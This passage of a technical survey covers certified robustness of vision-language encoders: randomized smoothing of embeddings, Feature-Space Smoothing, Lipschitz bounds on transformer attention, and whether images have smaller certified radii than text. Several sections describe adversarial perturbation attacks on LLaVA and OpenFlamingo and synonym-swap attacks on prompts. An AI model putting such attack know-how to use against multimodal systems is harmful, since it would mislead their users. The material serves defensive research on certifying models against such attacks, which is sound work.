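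The derivation uses only the length of f's outputs, so it holds even if f is discontinuous. *RetrievalGuard* (2022), which smooths encoders for image search, uses the sign function to discuss how tight its bound is. The sign function jumps from −1 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Smoothing turns the jump into an S-shaped curve whose slope at zero is exactly √(2/π)/σ, so no smaller constant could hold for every encoder.

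The smoothed embedding g(x) is usually shorter than 1 because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel. Rescaling it to length 1 would raise the Lipschitz constant, but picking the text with the highest dot product doesn't require rescaling.

### From classifiers to embeddings

Randomized smoothing became popular as a method for classifiers. In the 2019 version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the smoothed classifier outputs the most common label. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, restate the guarantee. If a noisy copy gets the top label with probability p, an input change of length ε leaves that probability at no less than

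Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the change, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. The top label keeps its majority until the image reaches that boundary, so σΦ⁻¹(p) is a certified radius. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32.

Also in 2019, Salman, Li and colleagues recast this guarantee as a Lipschitz bound. The probability p has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.40/σ, but it can change that fast only near p = 0.5. The transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p) has a constant of 1/σ, and bounding it accounts for p changing more slowly when predictions are confident. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the bound on p gives a radius of 0.31, while the bound on Φ⁻¹(p) gives 0.58.

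These results concern a vote among fixed classes. Kumar and Goldstein wanted a guarantee for any kind of output, including images and sets, as long as there is a distance between outputs. Their smoothed function returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input. Suppose a ball of radius R around the clean image's centre contains more than half of the outputs after any input change of length ε. The smallest ball for the changed image then has radius at most R. It contains at least half of the same outputs, so the two balls share a point and their centres are at most 2R apart.

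To find R, they apply the 2019 guarantee to whether an output lands inside the ball. Before allowing for sampling error, the ball must contain about 69% of the clean image's noisy outputs when ε = σ/2, and about 98% when ε = 2σ. They approximate the centre by the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which loosens the bound to 3R. This bound limits how far this image's output can move, and it holds with 99% probability.

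Center Smoothing doesn't need the encoder's outputs to be bounded, and a few wild outputs hardly affect the centre. Averaging lacks both advantages, but it gives a single constant for all inputs, and Pautov and colleagues used that constant for few-shot learning. In this task, a nearest-prototype classifier like that of Khan and colleagues has only a few examples of each class and uses their mean embedding as the prototype. The distance from g(x) to the boundary between the nearest prototype c₁ and the next nearest c₂ is

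(‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

Dividing the distance from g(x) to the decision boundary by the Lipschitz bound √(2/π)/σ gives a certified radius. For example, if two prototypes are 1 apart and g(x) lies 0.5 from one and 0.9 from the other, then g(x) is 0.28 from the boundary, and the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.088.

The published certificate needs two corrections. Its formula squares ‖c₁ − c₂‖ in the denominator, which overstates the distance when the prototypes are less than 1 apart. It also uses only the two nearest prototypes, although the boundary with a third can be nearer, as in the CLIP example.

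*Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to pretrained speech encoders, again with the two nearest prototypes, but used the transformed bound of Salman, Li and colleagues. When the prototypes have length 1 and the boundary is a distance γ away, this bound gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2), while the plain Lipschitz constant gives 1.25σγ. The radii are nearly equal at γ = 0.3 (0.39σ and 0.38σ), but at γ = 0.8 they are 1.28σ and 1.00σ. In the paper's tests, the improvement over Smoothed Embeddings was marginal.

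### A bound on the angle between embeddings

A certificate tied to a list of prototypes has to be recomputed whenever the list changes. Xia and colleagues bound the embedding's direction instead, so that different tasks can reuse the guarantee. Their method, Feature-Space Smoothing, starts from a "Gaussian robustness score", which measures how well an image's embedding survives noise:

S(x) = ½(1 + E[cos(f(x + ξ), f(x))]).

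The score is 1 if noise never moves the embedding and 0.5 if noisy embeddings are on average perpendicular to the clean one. For any attacked image x′ within ε of x, the cosine between the smoothed embedding g(x′) and the original embedding f(x) is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

as long as this is positive.

The proof holds f(x) fixed and rescales its cosine with any other image's embedding to a number from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving. The average of that number over the noise obeys the same rule as a smoothed probability, so an input change of length ε lowers its Φ⁻¹ by at most ε/σ. Undoing the rescaling gives a lower bound on the dot product g(x′) · f(x). Since g(x′) has length at most 1, its cosine with f(x) is at least as large as this dot product when the dot product is positive.

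If S = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and ε/σ is 0.5, so their difference is about 0.78. Φ(0.78) is also about 0.78, so the cosine is at least about 0.57. The plain Lipschitz constant would guarantee a cosine of only 0.40, because the dot product starts at 0.8 and can fall by 3.2 × 0.125 = 0.4.

Comparing with the original embedding f(x) is useful in practice because a language model trained on CLIP's ordinary embeddings needs inputs like f(x). But this comparison also makes the guarantee imperfect even without an attack. With S = 0.9 and ε = 0, the cosine bound is 0.8.

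Xia and colleagues use a cosine of 0.5 as their standard for a protected embedding. The bound stays at or above 0.5 up to a radius of

σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − 0.67),

which is 0.15 in the example. An image with a score below 0.75 gets no radius at all.

For retrieval, where the task is to pick the text that best matches an image, they calculate how close the attacked embedding must stay to the original for the top text to remain on top. If the cosine scores of the top text and a competitor differ by g, and the two texts have a cosine similarity of ρ, the required cosine is

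√(1 − g²/(2(1 − ρ))).

The competitor with the strictest condition sets the requirement, which is hard to meet when texts are similar. With the earlier gap of 0.05 and similarity of 0.8, the required cosine is 0.997, so S must exceed 0.998 before the method can certify any radius. Working directly with the smoothed scores gave 0.025 for the same gap, provided that smoothing preserves the gap. The angle bound is weaker here because it has to allow for movement in every direction, including those that don't favour the competitor.

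### A denoiser and a mapper

Ordinary encoders have low scores because their training didn't include heavy noise. Xia and colleagues freeze the encoder and add a module on each side of it. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans up the noisy image before it enters the encoder. A "smoothness mapper" of three small blocks then adjusts the embedding to bring it closer to the clean image's. Training needs no labels, since the clean image's embedding is the target.

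The additions don't invalidate the proof, because the denoiser, encoder and mapper together are still a function from images to vectors. If the denoiser works badly, the score falls and the certified radius shrinks, but the guarantee remains correct.

They trained the modules on 5,000 ImageNet images from 50 classes and tested them on 2,500 other images from the same classes, with 10,000 noise samples per image. SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are encoders of the same general type as CLIP. The table gives the average radius within which the cosine bound stays above 0.5.

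| Encoder | σ = 0.25, no modules | σ = 0.25, both modules | σ = 0.5, no modules | σ = 0.5, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 (So400m/14) | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Without the modules, doubling the noise didn't help CLIP and nearly wiped out EVA-CLIP's radius, because the extra noise raised σ but lowered the score. With the modules, the extra noise increased the average radius for all three encoders. The radius varied between images, though, which an average doesn't show. At σ = 0.5, 94.3% of CLIP's images had a certified radius of at least 0.25, 37.2% reached 0.5 and 0.8% reached 0.75. It is unclear how well the modules would work on images unlike those in the 50 classes.

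### Attacks on the smoothed encoders

Xia and colleagues then attacked the encoders, with both modules in place, using changes much larger than the certified radii. Under their stronger attack at ℓ2 size 1, every CLIP embedding kept a cosine above 0.5 with the clean one. The share that did so was 98.0% at size 2 and 58.2% at size 4. The certificate covered almost no images at size 0.75, so it appears to understate CLIP's resistance several times over, unless better attacks exist.

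EVA-CLIP did much worse. Its average certified radius was only a fifth smaller than CLIP's, but 57.2% of its embeddings stayed above 0.5 at size 1 and 30.2% at size 2. Evidently, encoders with similar certified radii can have very different true radii.

For classification, they trained a small extra layer to tell the 50 ImageNet classes apart. At σ = 0.5, the CLIP version had a certified accuracy of 72.6% at radius 0.5 and 50.0% at radius 1. Its average radius was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for ordinary randomized smoothing, which certifies the vote directly, so certifying the vector first reduced the average radius only slightly. These figures aren't comparable with LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1, which is for 1,000 classes.

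The classification radii are larger than those in the table. Xia and colleagues attribute this to embeddings that drift without crossing a decision boundary, but that can't be the whole explanation. If two class vectors are perpendicular, even an embedding that coincides with the winning one is guaranteed to stay on its side only if its cosine with the perturbed embedding stays above 0.71, which is stricter than 0.5. The rest of the improvement probably comes from the trained layer, which may map noisy copies of an image to more similar vectors.

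The attack results make classification look more robust than it is, because the attacks were designed to turn the embedding away from its original direction, not to change the class. CLIP's accuracy was still 86.2% under these attacks at size 16. An attack aimed at the class scores would be a fairer test.

Matching photographs with captions from COCO, a collection of captioned images, was harder because many captions are close to one another. CLIP's average certified radius for the top caption was 0.100 at σ = 0.25 and 0.035 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the method certified 9.3% of CLIP's top captions at a radius of 0.5. This is puzzling because on ImageNet the cosine bound at that noise level and radius was above 0.5 for practically no image, and close captions need a bound much nearer 1. The photographs differ, but so large a discrepancy needs explaining before anyone relies on the 9.3% figure.

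### Tests inside multimodal language models

Xia and colleagues also put the smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, averaging only eight noisy copies at σ = 0.25. They attacked both models with changes of up to 16/255 per value. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy under FOA, which they treat as the strongest of their three attacks.

| LLaVA's image encoder | Captions | Classification | Science questions |
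|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 3.8% | 22% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 65% | 87.2% | 43% |
| FARE | 19% | 24.8% | 32% |
| TeCoA | 21% | 29.0% | 31% |

Smoothing barely lowered LLaVA's scores on clean images, which stayed at 92%, 92.4% and 54%. The tests were small, with 100 images for captioning, 500 images from 10 classes for classification and 100 questions. Averaging produced most of the improvement, raising classification accuracy under FOA from 3.8% to 70.4% without the denoiser or mapper.

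None of this protection is certified, because the attacks are far larger than the certified radii. At LLaVA's input size of 336 × 336 pixels, changing every value by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 37, more than a hundred times CLIP's average certified radius at this noise level. The attackers had access to the denoiser and mapper but used each attack's original settings. A stronger attack could well lower the smoothed results, as Malik and colleagues' ensemble lowered FARE's results. At 32/255, the smoothed ordinary encoder already fell to 35.2% on classification.

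The captioning test also shows that a high cosine between clean and attacked embeddings doesn't guarantee correct captions. Under FOA, this cosine averaged 0.67 for TeCoA and 0.59 for the smoothed ordinary encoder, yet TeCoA's captions were correct far less often. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the shift that adversarial training causes in clean embeddings. A bound on the angle between the two embeddings is most useful when the clean embedding is good.

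### An ℓ2 radius in pixels

A certified radius of 0.455 doesn't cover changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255, the smallest step between pixel values. Changing every value by the same amount t gives an ℓ2 length of 388t, which is 1.52 for t = 1/255. The length reaches 0.455 at t = 0.0012, or about 0.3/255.

An ℓ2 certificate looks better against changes to part of an image than against a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. The same radius covers changing about 13,000 of the values by one step each, or a single value by 116 steps.

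The noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, over 400 times the radius it certifies. Covering changes of 4/255 to every value would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. If the scores stayed the same, that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 6.7, which is several times the full pixel range and would make any image unrecognizable.

Korzh and colleagues, citing earlier work on the limits of smoothing, doubt that anyone can obtain an ℓ∞ certificate for audio that doesn't shrink as recordings get longer. An example with images partly answers this doubt. If each pixel becomes four copies with independent noise, a network can average the copies and halve the noise. The user can then double σ, which doubles the ℓ2 radius. The allowed change per value stays the same, because the ℓ2 length of an equal change to every value also doubles. Higher resolution therefore needn't make the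 certificate worse, but it doesn't increase the allowed change per value, which was small to begin with.

### Sampling and the chance of error

Every certificate relies on a finite sample of noise, because averaging over all possible noise is impossible. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 runs per image, while a 1-Lipschitz network needs one. The computing time is tolerable for a small encoder. Pautov and colleagues needed 0.04 seconds per image with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. Korzh and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples on three-second recordings, which took about 30 seconds for one speech encoder and 120 for another.

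Large radii require especially many samples. If all 10,000 noisy copies are assigned the same class, we can conclude at 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Certifying 4σ would take about 220,000 copies, all assigned that class, and certifying 6σ would take about 7 billion.

Everyday use can take much less compute than certification. Because only the encoder is smoothed, the language model, usually the larger part, still runs once. With eight samples instead of one, LLaVA's time per image rose from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. But an eight-sample average only roughly approximates the theorem's g. If the true average has length 0.8, an eight-sample average typically misses it by 0.21, while a 10,000-sample average misses it by 0.006. The eight-sample error is about half the embedding movement that the Lipschitz constant allows for an attack of size 0.125.

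Sampling also makes the guarantees probabilistic. With 99% confidence, up to 1 certificate in 100 may be wrong on average. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.001% takes about 2.5 times as many samples, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the inverse error rate.

However, the chance of error adds up across estimates. Korzh and colleagues' procedure estimates a separate distance for each enrolled speaker, and all the estimates must hold. With their default of 1,118 speakers and a 0.1% allowed chance of failure per estimate, their formula limits the total chance of failure only to 67%. The actual rate is probably far lower because the estimates are conservative, but a 67% limit makes for a weak guarantee. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance of failure per estimate would lower the limit to about 0.1%. They found that changing the allowance had little effect on certified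 accuracy, so this should be an easy fix.

Xia and colleagues describe a confidence bound for their classification baseline but use a plain estimate for the score S. A standard correction (Hoeffding's inequality, at 99.9% confidence) subtracts about 0.019 from a score based on 10,000 samples. This would reduce a CLIP image's radius from 0.455 to about 0.38 at σ = 0.5. A correction based on the samples' actual spread might subtract less, so the published radii are probably somewhat too large but of the right order of magnitude.

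### Lost detail

Noise that hides an attacker's changes also hides small features of the image. On COCO, the ordinary CLIP encoder ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of images. With smoothing, the certified figure at radius zero, meaning with no perturbation, was 51.9% at σ = 0.125, 45.2% at 0.25 and 26.8% at 0.5. Speech encoders also lose some accuracy. Smoothing with σ = 0.01 raised the equal error rate, where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, from 0.34% to 0.89% for one encoder and from 1.17% to 1.40% for another.

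One response is to match the noise level to the task. Distinguishing 50 kinds of object requires less detail than choosing among thousands of captions, and CLIP's best average radius for captions came at σ = 0.25. SigLIP 2, which is more robust to noise, still scored 43.9% on COCO at σ = 0.5. Better denoising also helps. In the 50-class test, CLIP's average radius was 0.34 with neither module, 0.73 with the denoiser and 0.82 with both. But a denoiser can't restore detail that the noise has erased, so it can't reliably recover what distinguishes two similar captions.

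Another response is to choose noise that resembles the expected change. In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024) smoothed ImageNet classifiers by randomly altering image properties such as brightness, blur or position. They certified 69% of 500 test images against any brightness shift of up to 0.4 on the 0–1 scale. A shift of 0.4 has an ℓ2 length of about 155 in a 224 × 224 colour image, far larger than any radius in the table for Feature-Space Smoothing. However, the guarantee covers only brightness shifts, not arbitrary pixel changes, and the researchers fine-tuned the classifier for each kind of alteration.

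Combining alterations caused the loss of detail again. Certified accuracy was 49% for images shifted by up to 56 pixels, but 6% for a combination of smaller shifts with changes in brightness and contrast. The paper describes some of these classifiers as "over smoothed", because the correct class often received less than half of the votes, which left the method with nothing to certify.

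## Whether transformer encoders can have a usable bound

Certificates based on a known Lipschitz constant L are useful only if L is finite and fairly small. Most vision-language encoders, including CLIP's ViT-L/14 and ImageBind's, are transformers. Their central operation, self-attention, has a finite Lipschitz constant only if its inputs are limited in size. This condition holds for images, so these encoders have a finite constant, but the upper bounds that researchers can prove for accurate transformers are mostly extremely large.

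### Why attention has no global constant

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, self-attention computes a score xᵢᵀAxⱼ for every pair, where A is a trained matrix. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights Pᵢ₁, …, Pᵢₙ that add up to 1, and the new token i is the weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by another trained matrix V. The weights Pᵢⱼ depend on the input, unlike the fixed weights of a linear layer.

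Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. The main step is easiest to see when each token is a single number, V is 1 and A is a positive number a. If token i is 0, all its scores are 0, so each weight is 1/n and the new token is the plain average. Its rate of change with respect to xᵢ is

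1/n + a × (variance of the tokens).

The 1/n term comes from moving one of the n numbers in the average, and the variance term comes from the change in the weights. When xᵢ rises slightly above 0, large positive tokens gain weight and large negative ones lose it. This shifts the average faster when the tokens are further apart. Because the variance can be arbitrarily large, the rate of change is unbounded.

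For example, take a = 1 and the tokens 0, s and −s. The rate is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.03 moves its output from 0 to about 95. The output can't go much further, because it is an average of the tokens and so lies between the smallest and the largest.

### What restores a bound

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the tokens that enter the first layer are bounded. Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set, although the constant depends on the input range.

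In later layers, normalisation limits the tokens. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. As Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, the tokens that enter attention therefore have a length of at most some R that depends only on the network's parameters. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is then at most

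√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms.

CLIP's ViT-L/14 splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches and adds one token, which becomes the image's embedding, so n is 257. Castin and colleagues' measurements on the language models BERT and GPT-2 imply that ‖A‖R² is at least about 100. If the same holds for CLIP and ‖V‖ is 1, the bound for one head is about 5,600. Their lower bound on the worst case, when V is the identity, is 16. The head's true constant on tokens of this size could be anywhere between the two.

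Normalisation can also make the bound very large. Brau and colleagues note that its gain diverges as the variance of a token's entries approaches zero, because it divides by their standard deviation. Software usually prevents this by adding a small number to the variance. With a typical value of 10⁻⁵, the gain is at most 316 if the learned scale is 1. One normalisation followed by one attention head then has a bound of about 1.8 million, and the product over ViT-L/14's 24 blocks is about 10¹⁵⁰, without counting the other layers. This is a rough calculation with assumed weights, and products of layer bounds usually far exceed the true Lipschitz constant. But it shows that a finite bound can be too large to be useful for certification.

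### More patches

Castin and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens, because moving one token can move every output. If every token gives nearly all its attention weight to the same token and V is the identity, moving that token by 0.1 moves all n outputs by about 0.1, so the stacked output moves by about 0.1 × √n. With the same V, the local Lipschitz constant is 1 when all the tokens are identical, regardless of how many there are.

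To find out how fast the constant grows on real data, the researchers computed the local constant of an attention layer in BERT and GPT-2 for passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. It grew roughly like n^(1/4) in BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2. They also built token sequences with one token in one place and all the others together in another, and for these the constant grew like √n. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n on real text, apparently because longer passages also had larger tokens, which raises R.

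Cutting a 224-pixel image into patches 7 pixels wide instead of 14 raises the number of patches from 256 to 1,024. If the weights and token sizes stay the same, the worst-case constant of each attention layer doubles, while at the n^(1/4) rate it rises by a factor of 1.41. Over 24 layers, the product of the bounds could rise by a factor of about 17 million in the first case and about 4,100 in the second.

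Raising the resolution has a similar effect. LLaVA's 336-pixel images have 576 patches, which raises a layer's worst-case constant by a factor of 1.5. An attack that changes every pixel value by a fixed amount also has an ℓ2 norm 1.5 times as large. Together, these increases raise the limit on how far the layer's stacked output can move by a factor of 2.25.

The n^(1/4) rate comes from short texts, so applying it to images is a guess. Growth could well be slower for images, because neighbouring small patches often look alike and attention is least sensitive when tokens are similar.

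Images have one advantage over text because n is fixed. Castin and colleagues suggest dividing the attention output by their bound, which would make the layer 1-Lipschitz, and call this a promising option for vision transformers. Dividing by 5,600 would leave attention with almost no influence on the result, but the divisor would be only about 62 if training kept ‖A‖R² near 1.

### Using the attention weights

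Castin and colleagues' formula has to cover every possible set of attention weights. A local bound can instead use the weights for a particular image, as Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) do in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*. Their bound for one head is

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ max ‖Mᵢ‖),

where X is the matrix of tokens, P is the matrix of weights and Mᵢ is softmax's Jacobian for token i. They prove that ‖Mᵢ‖ is at most p(1 − p + q), where p and q are the token's two largest weights. If two tokens share the weight equally, this is 0.5. If one token has a weight of 0.99 and another has 0.01, it is about 0.02. If 257 tokens have equal weights, it is about 0.004. The second term can therefore be over a hundred times smaller for one image than for another. The first term can't exceed √n, which it reaches when every token attends only to the same one.

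On a ViT-L with ImageNet images, this estimate exceeded ‖Mᵢ‖ by 3.5% on average, while an estimate based on p alone exceeded it by 85%. Yudin and colleagues also found that the bound for the whole attention head was tighter than earlier bounds, including the one from Castin and colleagues.

However, a certificate has to hold for every image within the certified radius, and the attention weights change from one image to the next. The bound also takes the maximum over all tokens, so a single token with evenly split attention makes it large. Yudin and colleagues use their result in training by adding a penalty that keeps ‖Mᵢ‖ small. The penalty improved robustness to attacks on CIFAR and on a small subset of ImageNet, but it doesn't give a certified radius.

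### The softmax constant

Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every ℓp norm. Many published bounds for attention use 1 instead.

The proof bounds the Jacobian of softmax, which has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere, where s₁, …, sₙ are the output weights. The absolute values in row i add up to 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is at most 1/2, and the matrix is symmetric, so the same holds for its columns. The largest of these row sums is the matrix's ℓ∞ norm and the largest column sum is its ℓ1 norm. A standard inequality extends the bound to every ℓp norm in between. No smaller constant is possible, because the norm approaches 1/2 when two outputs share nearly all the weight equally.

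An overestimate of this constant only makes certificates smaller than necessary, but an underestimate can make them false. Nair notes that a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues on certifiably robust transformers gave its value as 1/4.

Nair also tested vision transformers with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. He ran 100 images from each of two datasets through the models, added small random changes to the attention scores, and measured how far the softmax outputs moved. The ratio of output change to score change stayed below 0.5 for every head, layer and token, as the theorem guarantees. In language models it reached 0.4999, so trained networks come close to the limit. These tests perturb the scores inside the model, so they don't measure how much the model would amplify a change to the pixels.

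Using 1/2 instead of 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax halves the part of a layer's bound that comes from changes in the attention weights. Over 24 layers, this can reduce the product of the bounds by a factor of up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million. A reduction that large would bring a bound of 10⁸ down to about 6, but a bound of 10¹⁵⁰ only down to about 10¹⁴³.

### Attention designed to have a constant

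Another approach is to change attention itself. Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the negative of their squared distance instead of their dot product. Distant tokens then get very little weight, so they can't make the output change quickly. In the example with tokens 0, s and −s, the part of the rate that comes from the changing weights is 0.85 for s = 1 and practically zero for s = 10. The two matrices whose product is A must also be the same, because otherwise the constant can still be infinite.

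The resulting bound grows with the number of tokens n, in proportion to √n log n, but doesn't depend on their size. For a layer with 257 tokens and 16 heads of width 64, the bound is about 115 when all the weight matrices have norm 1. Kim and colleagues used L2 attention to build invertible networks for text and didn't certify any images.

LipsFormer, a vision transformer that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces more of the design. It rescales the vectors it compares, so the attention scores depend on the angles between them. Its normalisation subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and it gives each block's output a small weight before adding it to the block's input. Nair uses the 1/2 constant for softmax to remove a factor of 2 from LipsFormer's bound for attention, but one term still grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is about 66,000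 for 257 tokens. LipsFormer also doesn't limit its weight matrices during training, so its bound can grow.

### Transformers trained under a bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limit the weights after every training step. One method, spectral normalisation, shrinks the whole matrix. Another, the spectral cap, lowers only the singular values above a set limit. With a limit of 1, an ideal cap would turn the toy encoder diag(3, 0.5) into diag(1, 0.5). Calculating singular values at every step would be slow, so they approximate the cap by applying polynomials to the weight matrix. They pair it with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm, so they can calculate how strong the cap must be to bring the weights back within the limit.

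Newhouse and colleagues also change the architecture. An ordinary residual block can double a change even when its inner layer has a constant of 1, so 12 such blocks can amplify a change 4,096 times. In their version, the block outputs (1 − 1/N) times its input plus 1/N times the inner layer's output, where N is the number of layers. If the inner layer has a constant of 1, so does the whole block. They divide attention scores by the width d of the vectors instead of the usual √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz when its inputs have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. They also remove layer normalisation.

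The models predict text, and accuracy is the share of tokens they predict correctly. A model with 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare with a Lipschitz bound below 2. It had a lower loss than a larger standard model, although the researchers warn that the standard model may not have been well tuned. The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. The weight limit is the largest norm allowed for each weight matrix, on a scale adjusted for the matrix's shape.

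| Model | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

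The last model matched the standard transformer only after training on four times as much text.

The bound rises steeply because the new residual design works only while each inner layer has a constant of at most 1. Two weight matrices of norm 8 give a constant of about 57 after allowing for the activation function. With N = 12, the block's constant is then about 5.6, and the constants of 12 such blocks multiply to about a billion. Most of the remaining growth presumably comes from attention, because its bound depends on the size of its inputs, and the limits on that size grow from layer to layer once the weights can exceed norm 1.

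The true Lipschitz constants are probably far lower than the bounds. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160, while the standard transformer's largest was 148,480. But small activations on ordinary text are weak evidence about the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues leave methods that give tighter bounds, such as LipSDP, to future work.

Their constants use the largest root-mean-square size of any token, not the ℓ2 length of the whole input. If an encoder outputs one token, as CLIP does, and its input and output tokens have the same width, the same bound also holds in ℓ2. A bound of 10 would then give the radius of 0.0079 from the earlier CLIP example, while a bound of 10¹⁰⁵ would certify practically nothing. There is no table like this one for images and captions, so it is unclear how much accuracy an image encoder with a bound of 10 would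 lose.

### What would settle the question

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They think Lipschitz bounds on transformers are currently more useful for stable training than for certification. Randomized smoothing can certify a transformer, but only by averaging over noise. LipNeXt gets its results by replacing attention with shifts.

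A transformer that matched LipNeXt's clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet would show that attention isn't the obstacle to a usable bound. For vision-language models, the encoder would also have to match images with text about as well as CLIP does.

It would also need much larger radii. According to Hu and colleagues, research on Lipschitz-bounded networks commonly uses a radius of 36/255, and research on randomized smoothing commonly uses 1. For the cosine certificate to cover attacks of 4/255 per value, which have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, the global constant would have to be below about 0.16. A bound that holds only near each image would still have to be below 0.16 throughout a ball of radius 6.1 around that image. A constant defined for pixel changes measured in ℓ∞ might be a better target, because it would apply directly to the limit on each pixel.

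## Whether images have smaller certified radii than text

A vision-language model takes an image and text, and an attacker may be able to change either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, argue that the image is more vulnerable. They state as a corollary that images have a smaller certified radius than text if the text encoder's Lipschitz constant is at least 1. The version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings, *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, keeps the corollary. The proof misuses the Lipschitz inequality, but images could still be the more sensitive input, and several experiments provide evidence on this question.

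### Continuous pixels and discrete words

In systems like LLaVA, the image and word vectors enter the language model together, and attention compares every pair of vectors by the same rule. Wang and colleagues note that attention therefore doesn't distinguish between image and text. They hypothesise that, for small changes, the image has more influence on the output, because pixels vary continuously or nearly so, while words change in steps.

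Text can have larger certified radii than images because words are discrete. Suppose an attacker can only replace words with synonyms, and the closest synonym of every word in a prompt has a vector 0.5 away from the original. No replacement can then move a word's vector by as little as 0.3, so the prompt is safe at that radius however sensitive the language model is to its input. Images have no such gap, because an attacker can move an image by 0.3 or by 0.003, in any direction.

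An attacker also has far more altered images to choose from than altered prompts. If each word of a four-word prompt has 50 synonyms, there are about 6.8 million versions of the prompt, which an attacker could try one by one. A 224 × 224 colour image has up to 3^150,528 versions in which no pixel value changes by more than 1 on the 0–255 scale, and the attacker can use the gradient to decide which values to raise or lower.

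Wang and colleagues also replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, added random noise to the image, and measured how much each change altered the model's output token probabilities. The noise altered them more than the synonyms did.

### Measuring a change of wording

Comparing certified radii requires a way to measure changes in text. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) applies randomized smoothing to text classifiers, and Wang and colleagues use its measure for synonym swaps.

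Text-CRS ranks a word's synonyms by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the word's own, with the word itself at rank 0 and the most similar synonyms next. To smooth the classifier, it makes many copies of the text and replaces words at random, choosing a synonym of rank k with probability proportional to e^(−ωk). On a graph, these probabilities fall in equal-width steps on both sides of the original word, so the distribution is called a staircase.

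In the paper's example, "excellent" is one step from "good" and "admirable" is four steps away. With ω = 1, the noise picks "excellent" about 20 times as often as "admirable". The main experiments used ω between 0.02 and 0.1, so each step lowers the probability by only about 2% to 10%.

If the top label has probability p_A among these copies and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is the larger of

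log(p_A/p_B) / (2ω) and −log(1 − p_A + p_B) / ω.

This radius limits the sum of the ranks over all the words. Zhang and colleagues explain that a radius of 200 for a 50-word sentence allows every word to change to any of its four closest synonyms. It also allows four words to change to their fiftieth-closest synonyms, whose meanings may be quite different.

Such radii require a lot of noise. With the 100,000 samples that Zhang and colleagues use, and p_B set to 1 − p_A, a text's radius cannot exceed about 89 at ω = 0.1, even if every copy gets the same label. With more noise, at ω = 0.02, the limit is about 444, and a radius of 200 requires p_A to be at least 0.991.

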